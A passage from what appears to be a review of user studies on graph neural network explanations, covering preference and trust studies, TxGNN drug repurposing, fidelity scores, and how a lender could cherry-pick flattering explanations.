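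Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, also found that people preferred text. Sixty people with a background in computer science or engineering each compared a written rule with a subgraph five times, and they chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left node features out of the text, since a picture can't easily show them. The closest result, 36 to 24, came from a question where they deliberately used a small, simple subgraph, so text may have less of an advantage over the small pictures that masks usually produce. The explanations described how the GNN recognises a whole class, whereas a mask explains one prediction. Participants were told that there were "no right or wrong answers", so their choices show which explanation they preferred, not whether it led them to correct conclusions about the GNN.

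The expert ratings in *From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) are weaker evidence because the experts were the paper's own authors. They used the same eight dimensions as Cedro and Martens to compare GNNExplainer with their own method, GSPELL, which uses a language model to choose the supporting nodes. One author rated explanations for Cora and four rated explanations for a network of Amazon products. GSPELL scored higher than GNNExplainer for trustworthiness on Cora (3.1 against 2.7) and lower on Amazon (3.05 against 3.30). The raters didn't know which method had produced each explanation, but they could have guessed on Cora because GNNExplainer selected 18 nodes on average and GSPELL selected two.

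### Judging whether a prediction is right

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a GNN that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. TxGNN uses a medical knowledge graph with about 8 million edges, and GraphMask explains its predictions with paths that connect the drug to the disease through genes or other diseases. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged whether each of 16 predictions was correct (12 were). With explanations, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, and they spent longer on each decision. Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

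The gain in accuracy could mean that the paths helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, or that they made people more willing to agree. Someone who accepts half the predictions at random will be right about 50% of the time. Someone who accepts all 16 will be right 75% of the time, a relative improvement of 50%, without catching any of the four errors. Agreement could have increased in this study, because 8 of the 12 participants were unwilling to rely on the predictions without explanations. Huang and colleagues conclude that the paths helped experts identify failure points. Accuracy on the four wrong predictions alone would be better evidence for that than accuracy on all 16.

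The study is also the closest of these to real use, but participants worked through prepared cases in a session of about 65 minutes. A field study would follow people using masks in their own work and check how their decisions turned out, for example whether fraud analysts who saw masks froze fewer legitimate accounts.

*molIEreVIS* (2026) describes two other tools for the same experts. DrugExplorer also shows GraphMask paths. HypoChainer lets experts ask a language model about a prediction and bases the answers on connections in the knowledge graph. According to Habibi and colleagues, the experts who tried DrugExplorer wanted more specific details, and its summaries didn't match how they usually reasoned.

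| Study | Preference or acceptance | Trust or confidence | Feeling of understanding | Correct judgment of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cedro and Martens | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armgaan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Baghershahi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

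None of the six studies asked people to predict the GNN's output for a new graph, or included wrong explanations to see whether people noticed. Researchers could do both with the BA-2motifs shortcut. Suppose a GNN tells house graphs from ring graphs by the average number of edges at each node, and participants see a mask that wrongly highlights the house. They are then shown a ring graph with one extra edge and asked what label the GNN will give it. Anyone who believed the mask would answer "ring", but the extra edge raises the average from 2 to 2.08, so the GNN would answer "house".

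### How a mask becomes a false belief

The number of parts an explanation displays can mislead users. Cedro and Martens show seven features and seven nodes, a limit based on psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper about how much people can hold in mind. That limit is unrelated to how many parts the GNN uses. For one basketball player, the seven features had scores of 0.615, 0.599, 0.561, 0.530, 0.462, 0.441 and 0.248. The data contain 42 features, and the players average more than 50 Twitter connections each. An eighth feature with a score of 0.247 would have been left off the chart, and the user would probably have assumed that it didn't matter.

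People may then take a highlighted part to be a real-world cause. The narrative for this player said that the GNN gave weight to his position, small forward, and that players in this position "often command higher salaries". GPT-4o supplied that reason, since GNNExplainer's output doesn't show why clubs pay some players more. A reader can't easily tell which sentences come from the mask. The narrative also left out the feature with the highest score, the position power forward–center. He apparently didn't play that position, so its high score might have led a careful reader to question the mask.

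Even a faithful mask would not support the causal claim. Suppose the GNN predicts a high salary because the player has Twitter connections to well-paid players. If those connections correlate with salary only because highly paid players tend to know one another, following more of them wouldn't get him a raise.

A familiar pattern can also seem to confirm an explanation. Huang and colleagues looked at TxGNN's top drug suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disease that affects brain development. It was zolpidem, a sedative, which seemed a poor choice for underactive brains. The explanation connected zolpidem to the disease through a gene linked to autism. The researchers then found reports that the drug can temporarily wake underactive neurons, and concluded that the model's rationale agreed with medical evidence.

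This may be a useful lead for someone looking for treatments, whether or not TxGNN used that path, but it is weak evidence about the model. The graph's edges record associations from biomedical research, so almost any path through it consists of plausible medical facts. Because the graph has 8 million edges, a path that the GNN ignored could also have led to a convincing story.

People who judge explanations by familiarity can also reject good ones. In one dataset used by Armgaan and colleagues, a GNN predicts which users of a question-and-answer site will stay active. Inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, so the explanation for the inactive class, which described users connected to other inactive users, looked like a mistake. When the researchers checked the GNN's predictions, they found that it was wrongly labelling the neighbours of inactive users as inactive as well. The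 explanation accurately described the GNN's behaviour, though not the users' real connections, and it helped show why the GNN's predictions for that class were often wrong.

Finally, people may read an average score as a guarantee for their own case. In the tests by Baghershahi and colleagues, GNNExplainer's masks preserved the GNN's label for 96.5% of nodes on Cora. The label changed for about seven of the 200 test nodes, and a user can't tell from the average whether theirs is one of them. Even when the label is preserved, this is weak evidence for the explanation, because random subgraphs of about the same size preserved it 93.7% of the time.

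Explanations can average 100% fidelity even when the explainer has selected nothing. On LIAR, a fake-news dataset, PGExplainer returned masks of all zeros. Baghershahi and colleagues treated these as showing only the node being classified, and the masks scored 100% because the GNN gave each node the same label without its neighbours. A user who heard only that the explanations had perfect fidelity would not know that the masks were all zeros.

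Huang and colleagues similarly concluded that GraphMask's explanations accurately reflect TxGNN's internal reasoning, based on a measure of accuracy over many drug–disease pairs. The model scored 0.890 with the whole graph, 0.886 with the 15% of edges that GraphMask rated above 0.5, and 0.628 with the remaining 85%. But the measure compares predictions with the known answers, not with TxGNN's original predictions. The masked model could change its answers for some pairs and still keep the same score if its gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

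### When the lender chooses the score

These misunderstandings can happen when everyone is honest. A company could also mislead people deliberately by choosing a flattering score, as Azzolin and colleagues warn. Suppose a lender's GNN gives an application a 0.90 probability of refusal. The applicant has missed some payments and has relatives who defaulted on loans, while the rest of the file supports approval. The lender runs the GNN on different parts of the file, with these invented results:

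| What the GNN receives | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| The whole file | 0.90 |
| Only the missed payments | 0.88 |
| Only the relatives' defaults | 0.86 |
| Everything except the missed payments | 0.85 |
| Everything except the relatives' defaults | 0.40 |

The missed payments have a better Fidelity− than the relatives' defaults (0.02 compared with 0.04), but a much worse Fidelity+ (0.05 compared with 0.50). A lender that does not want to admit that it judges people by their relatives can truthfully report the missed payments as the explanation, with a Fidelity− of 0.02. The applicant may then pay off the debts and apply again. If this affects the GNN in the same way as deleting the missed payments, the probability of refusal will still be 0.85.

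The lender can also choose the explainer, the cutoff and the random seed. GNNExplainer's masks vary between runs, so the lender might get one without the embarrassing edges by running it a few more times. The applicant sees only the final mask and can't run the GNN, so they can't find out how many others the lender discarded.

A lender could fairly object that publishing the GNN's weights, or a full list of what affects its predictions, would reveal its model or help people cheat. The objection is much weaker for the name of a score, the type of edit and the cutoff, which reveal little about how the model makes decisions. Lenders could also fix these settings before looking at any results and use the same ones for every applicant, which would make it harder to pick a convenient mask.

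A regulator could check the lender's claims without seeing the GNN's weights. Fidelity scores need only the GNN's outputs, and Liu and colleagues' search method also finds explanations from the GNN's predictions alone. The regulator would need permission to run the GNN on the applicant's file and on edited versions of it.

### What a report to the user should state

The necessary information for a single prediction fits in a short table. This example uses the earlier molecule, which a GNN classifies as mutagenic with a probability of 0.92. The figures are again invented.

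| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score definition | Fidelity− is 0.02 and Fidelity+ is 0.57, both measured as changes in the probability of "mutagenic" for this molecule |
| Perturbations | Deleted bonds, with all atoms and their features left in place |
| Threshold | The 10 highest-weighted of 31 bonds; the tenth has a weight of 0.56 and the eleventh 0.55 |
| Random masks of equal size | Of 100 random sets of 10 bonds, 31 have a Fidelity+ of at least 0.57 |
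| Agreement across runs | Six of the 10 bonds were in the top ten in all 10 runs |

The fourth row shows that nearly a third of the random masks matched or beat the Fidelity+ of 0.57, which makes that score less impressive than it looks on its own. Baghershahi and colleagues found that on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, removing the nodes GNNExplainer selected lowered the GNN's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, the same drop as removing an equal number of random nodes. On Cora, removing GNNExplainer's nodes lowered accuracy by 15.8 points, compared with 7.8 for random nodes, so its choices did make a difference there.

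The chemist can see from the threshold and agreement rows that the picture could easily have included the eleventh bond, and that four of the highlighted bonds depend partly on the random start. A display could show this dependence by drawing the six stable bonds in a darker colour than the other four.

*From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (2026) proposes a related standard for drug repurposing, in which each explanatory path would come with its uncertainty, its robustness and the source of every edge. The sources would help a pharmacologist check whether the path is medically sound, but they can't replace the comparison with random masks because they would not show whether the GNN used the path.

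It is unclear how much these details would help people. The narratives raised trust without adding evidence about the GNN, and a detailed report might do the same just by looking thorough. Researchers could test this by giving people complete reports for real and random masks and checking whether people trust the random ones less.
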